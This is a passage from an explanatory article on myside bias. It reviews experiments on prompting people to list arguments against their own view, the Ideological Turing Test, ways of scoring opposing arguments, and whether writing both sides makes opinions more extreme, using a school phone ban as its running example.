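Students who had to defend the proposal could write a one-sided essay only by leaving out their own objections to it, and asking them for balanced research did nothing to prevent that. The groups were small, and the 11% represents only two essays, but the difference between the two rows was statistically reliable. The instruction therefore looks promising if Dana is writing in favour of the phone ban, but there is no sign that it would help if a researcher had told her to argue against it.

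Wolfe and Britt also used the experiment to test the idea that people tend to include only claims and reasons they personally agree with. Their source for this idea is Nussbaum and Kardash (2005), who studied how goal instructions and reading material affect the counterarguments people write. If the idea is right, students arguing for the unpopular proposal should have found it easy to mention the case against it. But 43% of them left it out, while 36% of the students arguing against the proposal left out the case for it. The difference was not reliable.

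Nearly all students read most of the pages on both sides, with or without the balanced instruction, but their notes differed more. Among students who knew their side before they began and received no balanced instruction, 42% took no notes on the other side, compared with 4% across all the other conditions. Telling students their side only after they had finished reading also made their notes more balanced, but not their essays. The balanced instruction may have worked partly because students took it as a hint about the kind of essay the researchers wanted.

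### General advice and detailed goals

In their second experiment, Wolfe and Britt also tested advice on handling opposing arguments. The 84 students wrote with a booklet of the same 16 arguments beside them. Some first read a paragraph called "Know the Opposition", which described how skilled writers rebut, concede or dismiss opposing arguments. The paragraph had no effect on whether they mentioned the other side, although they presumably understood it, since they later reread it and summarised it in their own words.

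One possible reason is that the booklet had already led most students to mention the other side, as 14 of the 21 who read no advice did. But the advice could still have helped the other seven, and its wording may have been part of the problem. Students who had to do balanced research knew what to do in the next half hour, whereas "Know the Opposition" was about good writers in general and recommended mentioning opposing arguments only "sometimes".

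Another paragraph, "More Than Just the Facts", explained that facts alone rarely make a good argument, but did not mention the other side. Among students who scored high on questions from a law school admission test, it raised the share who used opposing material from 45% to 71%. Among low scorers, the share fell from 90% to 57%. Wolfe and Britt had not predicted this split and advise caution about it. Still, it gives teachers a reason to check whether their general writing advice discourages some students from mentioning objections.

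Specific goals seem to work better than general ones. In *Do Goals Affect the Structure of Students' Argumentative Writing Strategies?*, students given an elaborated goal wrote more persuasively and responded more to alternative standpoints than students given a general goal.

Teachers can also build the request into the structure of an essay. *Secondary students’ dialectical reasoning skills demonstrated in lightly scaffolded essay*, a paper presented in April 2026, analyses 250 persuasive essays by students in grades 7 to 12, from 30 classrooms in low-resourced US schools. The assignment gave students prompts within each paragraph to encourage dialectical reasoning (weighing opposing positions against each other), but no help in connecting the paragraphs. The students proved capable of this kind of reasoning, though since all the essays had prompts, it is hard to say how many would have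 managed without them. The paper still suggests that written prompts can be useful in ordinary classrooms, where no teacher has time to interview every student as Perkins's team did.

### Letting people look things up

People may give few otherside arguments because they don't know any more. Ellingsen (2017), in *Informal reasoning with and without the Internet*, tested this by varying whether people could go online during the task that Toplak and Stanovich had used. Those who could go online gave more otherside arguments. Asking for both sides and letting people search seems to work better than only asking for both sides.

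Information doesn't remove the imbalance, though. The Chinese students in *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* had just read arguments for and against genetically modified food, and most of them still gave more arguments for their own side.

Whether to allow searching depends on what the exercise is for. If a teacher wants Dana to learn the case against the phone ban, it makes sense to let her look it up. If a researcher wants to know which objections Dana can think of herself, internet access is a problem, because she could copy them from a parents' forum.

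People who spent longer on the questions also tended to reason differently from those who finished sooner. Ellingsen suggests studying what makes people stop searching for arguments. A quota gives people a reason to keep searching when they would otherwise have stopped.

### Sample wordings, from weak to strong

The table gives example wordings for Dana's phone ban. The expected results are rough estimates, because they come mostly from small experiments with students and no experiment has compared all these wordings.

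| Wording | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| "Write down your thoughts about whether the school should ban phones." | About four in five arguments support the person's own side. |
| "Good thinkers know the other side's case. Write down your thoughts about the ban." | Probably little or no change. |
| "Write down reasons for and against the ban." | Some otherside arguments from most people, but still more for their own side. |
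| "Give as many reasons as you can, even minor ones, and make sure you cover both sides." | About one more otherside argument, and a myside ratio of around 0.55 to 0.6. People may give slightly fewer reasons for their own side. |
| "Before you write, read enough to understand both the case for the ban and the case against it." | Fewer essays that ignore the other side, at least when people are defending their own view. |
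| "You have given one reason against the ban. Please give three more." | Several more otherside arguments, including some that people consider stronger than their first. |
| The same request from an interviewer, who then asks the person to explain each objection, pick the strongest and try to add another. | Perhaps five more otherside arguments, with more detail. If the interviewer also asks for more myside arguments, the balance may be no better than after a plain request. |

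The instruction to read before writing suits essays better than lists, and the quota suits someone who has already written a first list. A researcher who wants to measure how balanced Dana's arguments are without extra prompting should collect her first list before using any of the stronger wordings.

A quota also makes padding more likely. Dana could meet it with three trivial objections, which would lower her myside ratio from 0.8 to 0.5 even though she had barely explained why a thoughtful parent might oppose the ban.

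## Checking whether the opposing arguments are any good

If Dana were asked for three more objections, she might end up with either of these sets, and the myside ratio would be the same for both. In both cases, she also has her original four reasons for the ban, and she considers distraction in lessons the most important of them.

| List A | List B |
|---|---|
| A parent may need to reach a child in an emergency. | A parent may need to reach a child in an emergency. |
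| Pupils like their phones. | Some pupils rely on a phone to translate or to monitor their diabetes. |
| Phones are expensive. | Somebody will have to collect, store and hand back several hundred phones a day. |
| Some parents are too feeble to say no to their children. | Bored pupils will message each other on their school laptops instead. |
| Myside ratio: 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | Myside ratio: 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |

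The last three objections in List A are weak for different reasons. The price of phones has little to do with whether a school should ban them. The remark about feeble parents is a caricature, since no opponent of the ban would give it as a reason. Pupils do like their phones, and some opponents might well say so, but it is far from their best argument. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on fallacies, calls this last case a "weak man". It points out that a weak man can be a completely accurate account of an argument that opponents make, unlike a straw man, which distorts what they say. A "hollow man" is an argument that nobody makes.

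List B is better, and its last objection is the only one that counts against Dana's main reason. If pupils would switch to their laptops, a ban on phones wouldn't do much for their attention. The point about emergencies doesn't weaken that reason, because Dana can agree that parents sometimes need to reach their children and still think that phones ruin lessons.

Onoda (2022), in *The effects of qualitative myside bias on polarization to a position*, separates these two kinds of one-sidedness. People show quantitative myside bias if they give more reasons for their position than against it. They show qualitative myside bias if they give no valid objection to their most important reason, however many other objections they list. Dana would show qualitative myside bias, even with a thoughtful list, if she replaced the point about laptops with, for example, the point that children have to learn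 to manage their phones. The students in Onoda's experiments found it difficult to refute their most important reason.

Some main reasons, though, are hard to refute because they are right. If Dana wanted to ban phone use while driving because it causes crashes, her failure to find a valid objection would not show much bias. Before marking someone down, a judge should check that an informed opponent could do better.

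### The Ideological Turing Test

A judge who has never met a serious opponent of the phone ban may not recognise a caricature of one. The Ideological Turing Test avoids this problem by using real opponents as judges.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on the website Econlib (2011), in reply to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan considered it a sign of objectivity and wisdom to be able to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their supporters do.

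Researchers had tried something similar long before it had this name. In 1972, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who were "hawks" or "doves" on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements about their own side. According to the account quoted on Econlib (2013), hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, but also 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. So there was some caricature, mainly of hawks, but without the comparison to statements from their own side, doves would have looked much worse at describing hawks than they were.

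Brand and colleagues turned the idea into a test that researchers can run on hundreds of people. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of the debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. The data are from March to May 2022 (Stafford, 2026, *Understanding the reasons for vaccine hesitancy*).

Participants imagined chatting with someone on each side and answered "What might this person say to you?" Each participant gave three reasons per side, which produced 1,200 arguments per topic, half of them written by people imitating the other side.

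Another 1,200 people rated the arguments on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each read 60 arguments, and ten raters from each side judged each argument. The raters did not know which side the writer was on.

Before raters saw the arguments, the researchers put them all into the first person, because "they might be scared of needles" would have revealed that the writer didn't hold the view. They also removed sarcasm and insults. One participant had written that vaccine refusers were "idiots" who thought they would become magnetic, and raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". This editing lets the test measure whether people know the content of the other side's case, but it also lets somebody pass with an argument that would have offended real opponents in its original form.

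### How often the imitations passed

Brand and colleagues used two criteria. Under the absolute criterion, an argument passed if a rater who really held the view chose "agree" or "strongly agree", which is 6 or 7 on the scale. Under the relative criterion, the rating had to reach a pass mark set by genuine arguments:

pass mark = average rating that people who hold the view give to arguments from their own side, rounded to the nearest whole number

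The table shows how the imitations did. The pass marks are calculated from the reported averages.

| Writers | View they imitated | Average, genuine arguments | Average, imitations | Relative pass mark | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 6 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 6 | 49% | 54% |
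| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 6 | 54% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain | 5.12 | 4.88 | 5 | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave | 5.23 | 4.97 | 5 | 44% | 66% |

Under the absolute criterion, vegans appear to be very bad at imitating non-vegans. But non-vegans were lukewarm about arguments against veganism whoever wrote them, and even agreed slightly more with arguments for it (4.55). Vegans agreed strongly with almost any argument for veganism, so an imitator could easily win their agreement. After allowing for this difference, Brand and colleagues found no evidence that either side of any debate was better at the test. The results did not support the researchers' idea that minorities such as vegans might do better because they hear the majority's views all the time.

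The relative criterion also has a problem, because its pass mark is a rounded average. Non-vegans gave genuine non-vegan arguments an average of 4.49, so the pass mark was 4 and vegans passed even when a rater neither agreed nor disagreed. If the average had been 4.51, the pass mark would have been 5 and the pass rate would have been between 32% and 71%. For vaccine supporters, the pass mark was 6, which makes the two criteria identical, but the reported pass rates differ, so one of them may be an error.

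Brand and colleagues don't say whether 54% or 71% is a good result, and it's hard to say because even real vegans' arguments don't always get a 6 from other vegans. A 54% pass rate for imitated vaccine arguments would be excellent if genuine ones passed 60% of the time, but poor if they passed 90% of the time. The averages are more informative because they include the genuine arguments. Vegans imitated non-vegans almost perfectly, with a gap of 0.03 points between imitated and genuine arguments. The gaps for Brexit were about a quarter of a point. The largest gap, 0.75 points, was for vaccine opponents imitating supporters, a medium-sized difference (roughly d = 0.5).

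Brand and colleagues conclude that people on both sides understand each other well. That seems fair for veganism and Brexit. On vaccines, readers noticeably preferred arguments from people who actually held the position, and Stafford, one of the researchers, also says understanding was lower on that topic.

### Do people who pass think better of their opponents?

People who passed tended to judge their opponents less harshly and were more likely to say that those opponents had good reasons. The questions about opponents came from *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, by Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues. Participants answered them before writing any arguments, so the writing can't have improved their opinion of their opponents. The vaccine study did not include these questions.

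On Brexit, people who passed were only slightly more likely than those who failed to disagree that their opponents were ignorant (41% compared with 38%). On veganism, the gap in disagreeing that opponents were immoral was much larger under the absolute criterion (70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed), but it almost disappeared under the relative criterion (58% and 56%).

The large difference for veganism may have little to do with understanding opponents. Non-vegans passed the absolute criterion 71% of the time and vegans only 32%, so non-vegans accounted for about 69% of the passes but only about 30% of the failures. Vegans often object to eating animals on moral grounds, so they are probably more willing to call non-vegans immoral than non-vegans are to call them immoral. If so, the difference between passes and failures largely reflects a difference between non-vegans and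 vegans. The relative criterion, which both groups passed equally often, removes most of this problem and most of the difference.

People who said they spent more time researching the topic, or discussing it with those who disagreed, were no more likely to pass. On veganism they were less likely to pass the absolute criterion, but vegans probably discuss veganism more than other people do, so the difference may be due to being vegan rather than to the research or discussion.

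There is better evidence that hearing good reasons can improve people's view of their opponents. Stanley and colleagues found that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons, and that people think better of their opponents after seeing arguments for the opposing position. But the participants did not have to come up with those arguments themselves. If Dana has to write one and comes up with "pupils like their phones", she may think no better of the ban's opponents.

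### What a pass shows

Brand and colleagues deliberately asked people what an opponent might say, rather than for the best reasons against their own view, because they wanted to know whether people are aware of the range of reasons on the other side, including illogical ones. Raters likewise said how much they agreed with a reason, not how good it was. The check can therefore pass poor arguments that are popular and fail strong ones that are unfamiliar.

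Suppose Dana finds research on attention that undermines the ban more than any argument its opponents have made. If she presents this as the opponents' case, she risks creating what *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls an "iron man", an inappropriately strengthened version of somebody else's argument. Her argument would be a poor guide to what opponents think, but an excellent reason for her to reconsider. How to judge answers therefore depends on whether the exercise is meant to help people understand each other or to make them question their own opinions.

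Passing is also easier when nobody can ask questions. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half were lying, and they could earn a bonus for being believed. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and were paid for spotting the fakes. They did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. Committed partisans were just as convincing as less committed ones when they pretended to be on the other side.

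This is weak evidence of mutual understanding, because the readers called too many statements genuine regardless of what the statements said, so almost anybody could pass. The fakes did differ from the real statements, and a statistical model told them apart about 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that longer texts or a chance to interact might expose more of the fakes. Caplan's original version included an hour of questions, which would quickly expose someone who knew only the slogans.

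Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022) reached a gloomier conclusion: supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the US health care reform, had only a limited ability to represent each other's arguments. They described the most common arguments on both sides, with a reward for doing it well, and their imitations of the other side were compared with genuine arguments using language-processing software. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not the other side. The imitations also tended to be less extreme than the genuine arguments, the reverse of what happened with the hawks and doves, so looking for exaggeration isn't enough to catch a bad imitation.

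These results may conflict less than they seem to. Experimental History suggests that the issue or the form of the task could explain the difference, and the choice of judge probably matters too. Software can detect differences in wording and emphasis that human readers miss or don't care about. Yeomans's participants were also poor at telling genuine arguments from imitations. People seem to know the other side's case well enough to satisfy a reader, but not in the way its supporters do.

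Gamba and colleagues also call their University of Michigan debate experiment an Ideological Turing Test, but it mainly tests how arguing an assigned side affects people's opinions and feelings.

### Knowing the other side's reasons without volunteering them

Brand and colleagues' participants stated their opponents' reasons well, but they were required to give reasons for both sides. Perkins's students gave few opposing reasons in their first lists, when nobody had asked for them. These results are consistent, because someone can state opposing reasons well when asked and still offer few unprompted.

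Perkins's interviews support this explanation. When the interviewer pressed the students, without giving hints, they produced several more otherside arguments, so they must already have known most of those arguments or been able to work them out. The two studies involved very different people, though: American teenagers in the 1980s and British adults in 2022. A more convincing test would have the same people write a free list first and then imitate an opponent. If most of them left out reasons that they could state a few minutes later, ignorance would not explain their one-sided lists.

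Someone can know an opponent's reasons without treating them as reasons to doubt her own view. Dana might write "parents want to be able to reach their children" but privately dismiss it as something anxious parents say. This fits Catapano's explanation of why imagining an opponent can backfire. As the Association for Psychological Science reports it, people wrote arguments that suited the opponent's values and not their own. So a teacher who gets a one-sided list could first ask what an opponent would say, which most people can answer, and then ask which of those reasons gives the writer most cause for doubt.

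### A scoring guide

A judge can check each list in three ways.

| Check | How to do it | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | For each objection, ask whether it would count against the position if it were true. Drop repeats and irrelevant points. | Drop "phones are expensive". | Keep all four. |
| Acceptability to real opponents | Show the objections to several people who hold the opposing view, mixed with some that opponents wrote, and don't reveal who wrote which. | Opponents would probably accept the point about emergencies, perhaps the one about liking phones, and not the one about feeble parents. | Opponents would probably accept all four. |
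| Answer to the main reason | Ask whether any objection shows that the writer's most important reason is false, or supports the position less than it seems to. | None does. | The point about laptops does. |

The writer should pick her most important reason before she is asked for objections. Otherwise Dana could think of the point about laptops first and then decide that bullying had been her main concern all along, or she could pick whichever reason she found easiest to answer.

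A judge who supports the ban may find every objection to it weak, so it helps to have one judge from each side independently score each objection's relevance and its answer to the main reason, then discuss the cases where they disagree. Acceptability can be judged by comparison with the genuine objections. If opponents accept 70% of those and 65% of Dana's, she has understood their position about as well as other opponents do.

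The three results are better reported separately than added up, because a total would let Dana make up for ignoring her main reason by listing more objections to minor ones. If the purpose is to test Dana's opinion and not her knowledge of other parents, an unfamiliar objection that answers her main reason may also deserve credit, even if real opponents reject it.

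## Testing whether opinions move after people write both sides

Good objections to the phone ban might make Dana less sure of it, or she might decide she can answer them all and end up surer than before. Researchers have seen people move in both directions, but few of their experiments had the comparison groups needed to show why.

### Opinions after the long interview

At the end of each interview in Experiment 8, Perkins's interviewer asked whether the student wanted to change their first yes-or-no answer. By then the students had given nearly as many reasons against their position as for it. Three of the 20 changed sides. Of the other 17, four became more confident, one became less confident, and twelve gave the same confidence rating as before.

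The four-to-one split is weak evidence that thinking of objections makes people surer. If each of the five students had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. The split also leaves out the three students who changed sides. When they are included, four students moved away from their original position and four moved further into it.

Confidence in the original position fell by an average of 0.6 points on a scale from 1 (not at all confident) to 4 (very confident). Since the students who kept their position gained confidence overall, the fall must have come from the three who switched. The scale may also have missed some gains, because the average rating was already 3.2 at the start and anyone who began at 4 could not give a higher rating.

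Students with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less inclined to change their minds (a correlation of −0.55), and any change they made tended to be towards greater confidence (0.69). Perkins suggests that further thinking made the more intelligent students surer. However, the three students who switched probably account for most of the movement, so these correlations may largely reflect their scores.

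There was no comparison group, and the interviewer asked for the final answer face to face. A student might have switched to please an adult who had just spent a long time pressing for arguments on the other side, or refused to switch to avoid looking inconsistent. Students in Experiment 9, who were simply asked for both sides, also rated their confidence again after their first list, but Perkins reports only results about their arguments.

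### Becoming surer after writing both sides

Onoda asked 75 university students to write reasons for and against on four topics and to rate their confidence in the position they chose. Their thinking was more polarised after they had written the reasons, even though they had to consider both sides. This tendency may have been stronger among students who gave no valid objection to their most important reason.

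Onoda then tested whether an extra instruction would help. Of 130 students, some did the same task as before, while the others also had to consider whether their most important reason could be shown to be false. Dana would have to ask what evidence would show that phones don't distract pupils, or that pupils would be just as distracted without them. This is harder than adding another objection, because she can't avoid the reason that matters most to her.

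The students struggled with this, and polarisation again increased after writing. Onoda found some sign that students who showed less qualitative myside bias polarised less, but presents this only as a possibility. Even a firmly established link would be hard to interpret, because researchers can randomly assign the instruction but not whether students succeed at it. Those who found a valid objection may have already been less attached to their position, or chosen a reason that was easier to refute.

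All the students in both studies also wrote reasons for their own side, so the increase in polarisation could have come from those reasons rather than from the objections.

### Reading a list of pros and cons

*Evaluating ‘Pros’ And ‘Cons’* (1998) describes another study, of 24 students at the University of Sussex. Half supported experiments on animals and half opposed them. They also said whether they preferred supermarkets or local shops. On each topic, they rated their view, read six arguments for and six against, explained their opinion in writing as fully as they could, and rated it again.

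Eight of the 24 people changed their rating on animal experiments, four becoming more extreme and four less. Fourteen changed their rating on shopping. The researcher tested 13 of the shopping changes for direction. Nine of these were towards a less extreme view and four towards a more extreme one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

None of the six people with the strongest views on animal experiments changed their rating, compared with six of the ten with the strongest views on shopping. The paper suggests that arguments have less effect on opinions people are attached to. That is plausible, but five of the six who changed on shopping moved towards the middle, which people at the top of a scale often do when they answer a second time. There was no comparison group that gave both ratings without writing arguments in between, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the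 arguments.

A rating scale can miss a concession that the same person makes in writing. Six students who had rated themselves as opponents of animal experiments wrote that they accepted at least some of them. Three of the six lowered their rating at the end, but the other three left it unchanged, including one who had rated their opposition at 4 out of 5. Researchers could ask Dana to explain her final rating, in case she still answers 6 but now wants an exception for pupils with diabetes.

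Two other students, one on each side of the debate, read the same list of twelve arguments, and both said it had strengthened their views because the arguments for their own side outweighed the rest.

### Discounting the objections

Biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view readily while looking for flaws in evidence against it, could explain how those two students reached opposite conclusions. The term comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's (1979) capital punishment experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the experiment's design and repeat it with people recruited online in 2014.

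The original participants were 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty, chosen from 151 people because their views were strong and consistent. They read two invented studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. For each study, they first saw only the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had carried out each study on a scale from −8 to 8.

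| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, original | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, original | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both the original experiment and the replication, each side preferred the study that agreed with it. Supporters reported becoming more extreme by an average of 1.5 points and opponents by 1.7 in the original, compared with about 2.6 and 3.1 in the replication. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that biased assimilation was related to how much people reported changing. But when Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence, attitudes moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can evidently judge opposing evidence harshly and still give it some weight.

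In the original experiment, after seeing only a study's result, supporters and opponents both said they had moved in the direction it pointed. They reported moving apart only after reading about the methods and criticisms, which suggests that they used these details to discount the study they disliked. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer examining arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and so judge them weaker. Dana may do the same to her own objections. Her list would include the point about collecting several hundred phones, but not her immediate thought that other schools seem to manage.

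Some simple arithmetic shows how a list with more objections than supporting reasons could still make her surer. Suppose that the exercise leads her to think of m new reasons for the ban and o new objections, and that each objection counts for a fraction w of a supporting reason:

net push towards her own side = m − w × o

With four new supporting reasons, five new objections and w = 0.5, the result is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 in favour of the ban. She would become surer whenever w was below 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If she thought only of objections, m would be 0, and giving them any weight at all would move her towards the other side. People probably don't add up reasons this neatly, but the calculation suggests that if the aim is to make people less sure, asking for more reasons on both sides may partly defeat it.

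### Repeating one's own reasons

The psychologist Abraham Tesser found that people's attitudes can also become more extreme without new evidence, simply because they spend longer thinking about something. He suggested that people gradually bring their thoughts about it into line with their overall view. As Dana keeps thinking about the phone ban, she may dwell more on distraction and bullying and less on the occasional parent who can't get through.

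Stating an opinion repeatedly seems to have a similar effect. In an experiment by Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), the more often people stated their attitude to a political issue, the more extreme it became. Powell and Fazio had found no such effect in an earlier experiment.

In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) separated the effect of stating an opinion from that of hearing other people's. They put 140 students into groups of four whose members were on the same side of five political issues, such as national health care and cuts in military spending. The students met in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an issue the researchers had chosen. A fixed schedule determined how many times each student stated an opinion on an issue (zero to six) and heard somebody else's (zero to five), so that the two numbers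 were almost unrelated.

The more often students had stated their view on an issue, the more extreme their attitudes were afterwards. The effect was larger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. Researchers confirmed this in a second experiment by telling members of some groups to use each other's arguments and members of other groups to avoid doing so.

Dana does some of this repetition when she writes reasons for both sides, since she has to state her case for the ban again. But she also has to state the case against it, and no ally tells her she is right, so the effect is likely to be weaker for her than for Brauer's students. It should be strongest for someone who writes only reasons for her own side, which is one reason to include such a group in any test of the exercise.

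### Struggling to think of objections

Thinking of ten objections to the ban may shake Dana's confidence less than thinking of two. People notice how easily reasons come to mind as well as what the reasons are, so if Dana struggles to think of a tenth objection, she may conclude that there is not much to be said against the ban. Schwarz (2007) points out that most models of judgment predict that more objections would shake her confidence more, and that this prediction is often wrong.

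Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this idea on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out. In the second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told who had won and then listed either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. They then estimated how likely they would have thought the actual outcome was if they had not been told it.

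| Condition | Average estimate for the actual winner |
|---|---|
| Not told the outcome | 48% |
| Told the outcome, no list | 58% |
| Told the outcome, asked for two thoughts | 54% |
| Told the outcome, asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

The figure in the first row is for one side or the other, since those students had no actual winner to judge. Asking for two thoughts made no reliable difference. Asking for ten made the outcome seem more inevitable than asking for none, although the students came up with almost nine on average. They rated the task much harder than students asked for two did (a median of 6 versus 3 on a seven-point scale). The harder they found it, the more likely they thought the actual outcome was.

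How people explain the difficulty of thinking of alternatives also matters. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve made hindsight bias worse, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend went the other way.

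A high quota of objections might therefore backfire in the same way. But nobody in these experiments was defending a political opinion, and Perkins's students did not become surer overall after being given a quota. It still seems sensible for a teacher to ask Dana for two or three more objections instead of ten, and to mention that most people struggle to think of objections to their own view, however many there are. A researcher who wants a long list could ask participants how hard it was to write and check whether those who struggled most became surer.

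### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a well-known instruction that directly addresses biased assimilation. They argue that people make many errors of judgment because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and a further group was told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

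Lord and colleagues report that in both experiments, with 150 participants in all, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. The instruction to be fair makes it more obvious what the researcher wants to see, so it should have worked at least as well if participants had only been trying to please the researcher. Considering the opposite probably worked better because it gives people something specific to do, whereas people who are told to be fair usually think they already are.

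Considering the opposite differs somewhat from listing reasons for both sides, however. If Dana read a study in which pupils' marks did not improve after a ban, she could consider the opposite by asking whether she would find the same flaws in it if marks had gone up. This would make her a fairer judge of the study and might change her opinion, but an experiment on how people judge evidence can't establish that it changes opinions. In the exercise, the instruction would probably be most useful after she has written her objections, when she could go through them and ask whether she would dismiss an equally good reason for the ban so quickly.

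### How often opposing arguments make people more extreme

Arguments against people's views appear to make those views more extreme only rarely, which suggests that biased assimilation does not usually lead to attitude polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarisation after mixed evidence did occur, but infrequently. They distinguish polarisation from a neutral person forming a moderate opinion. A parent who moves from 4 to 5 on the phone-ban scale has taken a side for the first time, whereas one who moves from 5 to 7 has polarised. An average that combines the two kinds of change can make polarisation look more common than it is.

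Defenders of the older view replied that people might polarise only on issues they care about deeply. Velez and Liu (2024) tested this in *Confronting Core Issues*. They asked participants which issues mattered most to them and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments about those issues. They also encouraged participants to defend their side, which should have made polarisation more likely. In the first two experiments, participants read a random mixture of short arguments for and against their position. Later experiments used longer arguments against it, some of them deliberately hostile.

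| Arguments participants read | Strength of attitude | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: short, for and against | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Experiment 2: short, for and against | No detectable change | Lower |
| Experiment 3: a paragraph against | Lower | No detectable change |
| Experiment 5: milder argument against | No detectable change | Lower |
| Experiment 4: hostile argument against | Higher | Higher |
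| Experiment 5: hostile argument against | Higher | No detectable change |

For the last two experiments, the "certainty" column covers questions about how strongly people would defend their position. Velez and Liu added new measures in those experiments because many people were already at the top of the ordinary scales and could not score as more extreme. That limit could have hidden some polarisation in the earlier experiments, but the milder argument in Experiment 5 produced none on the new measures either.

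Velez and Liu conclude that people polarise when arguments become uncivil and vitriolic, not merely when they encounter a counterargument. This is mostly reassuring for the exercise, because Dana is unlikely to use abusive language when she writes objections to her own position. The risk of polarisation is greater if a teacher supplies objections from an angry online forum.

Velez and Liu's participants read arguments that somebody else had supplied, while Onoda's students had to write their own, including arguments for the position they already held. This difference might explain why the students who wrote both sides did polarise. Repeating their own case, or struggling to find a good objection to it, could have made them surer in a way that reading would not. They might also have become surer over the session anyway, and Onoda's design cannot separate these explanations.

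### What a sound test would need

To test whether opinions move, a researcher could randomly assign people to write reasons for both sides, to write reasons only for their own side, or, as a control group, to do an unrelated task. Everyone would rate their opinion and their confidence in it before and after the task.

The following invented figures show why the own-side group is needed. They use a 7-point scale on which higher numbers mean stronger support for the side the person started on.

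| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Own side only | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Both sides | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

Together, the rows show that writing about the issue moves people further into their position, and that writing objections cancels more than half of that shift. A researcher with only the last row would conclude instead that writing objections backfires. Onoda's findings are equally compatible with the pattern in these rows and with one in which the objections make people more extreme.

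Dana should also give a second rating later, perhaps after two weeks, since she may feel shaken just after writing down her objections and have forgotten most of them by the next parents' evening. In the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, the average gain in warmth did not last that long.

None of the experiments in which people considered both sides and then reported on their opinions has all of these features.

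| Experiment | Group without the task | Own-side group | Rated before and after | Delayed rating reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins, Experiment 8 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Onoda, both studies | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Evaluating ‘Pros’ And ‘Cons’* | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lord and colleagues, 1979 | No | No | No, people estimated their own change | No |

Most of these experiments were also small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

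n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here r is the correlation between people's ratings before and after. For a small effect of d = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 200 people, or 600 for all three. Without the first rating, each would need about 390. If Onoda divided the 130 students equally, each group had 65. At the same correlation, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.35, but likely to miss a smaller one.

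## Assigning people to argue only for the side they reject

If the researcher had told Dana to write only against the phone ban, she would not have had to repeat her case for it, as people do when they write reasons for both sides. Any new arguments she thought of would have been against the ban. If those arguments changed her opinion, psychologists would call this self-persuasion. Large experiments show that people tend to move towards a side they have had to argue, though usually not far. Psychologists have disagreed about why since the 1950s, and the answer affects how an organiser should set the task.

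### Two explanations of self-persuasion

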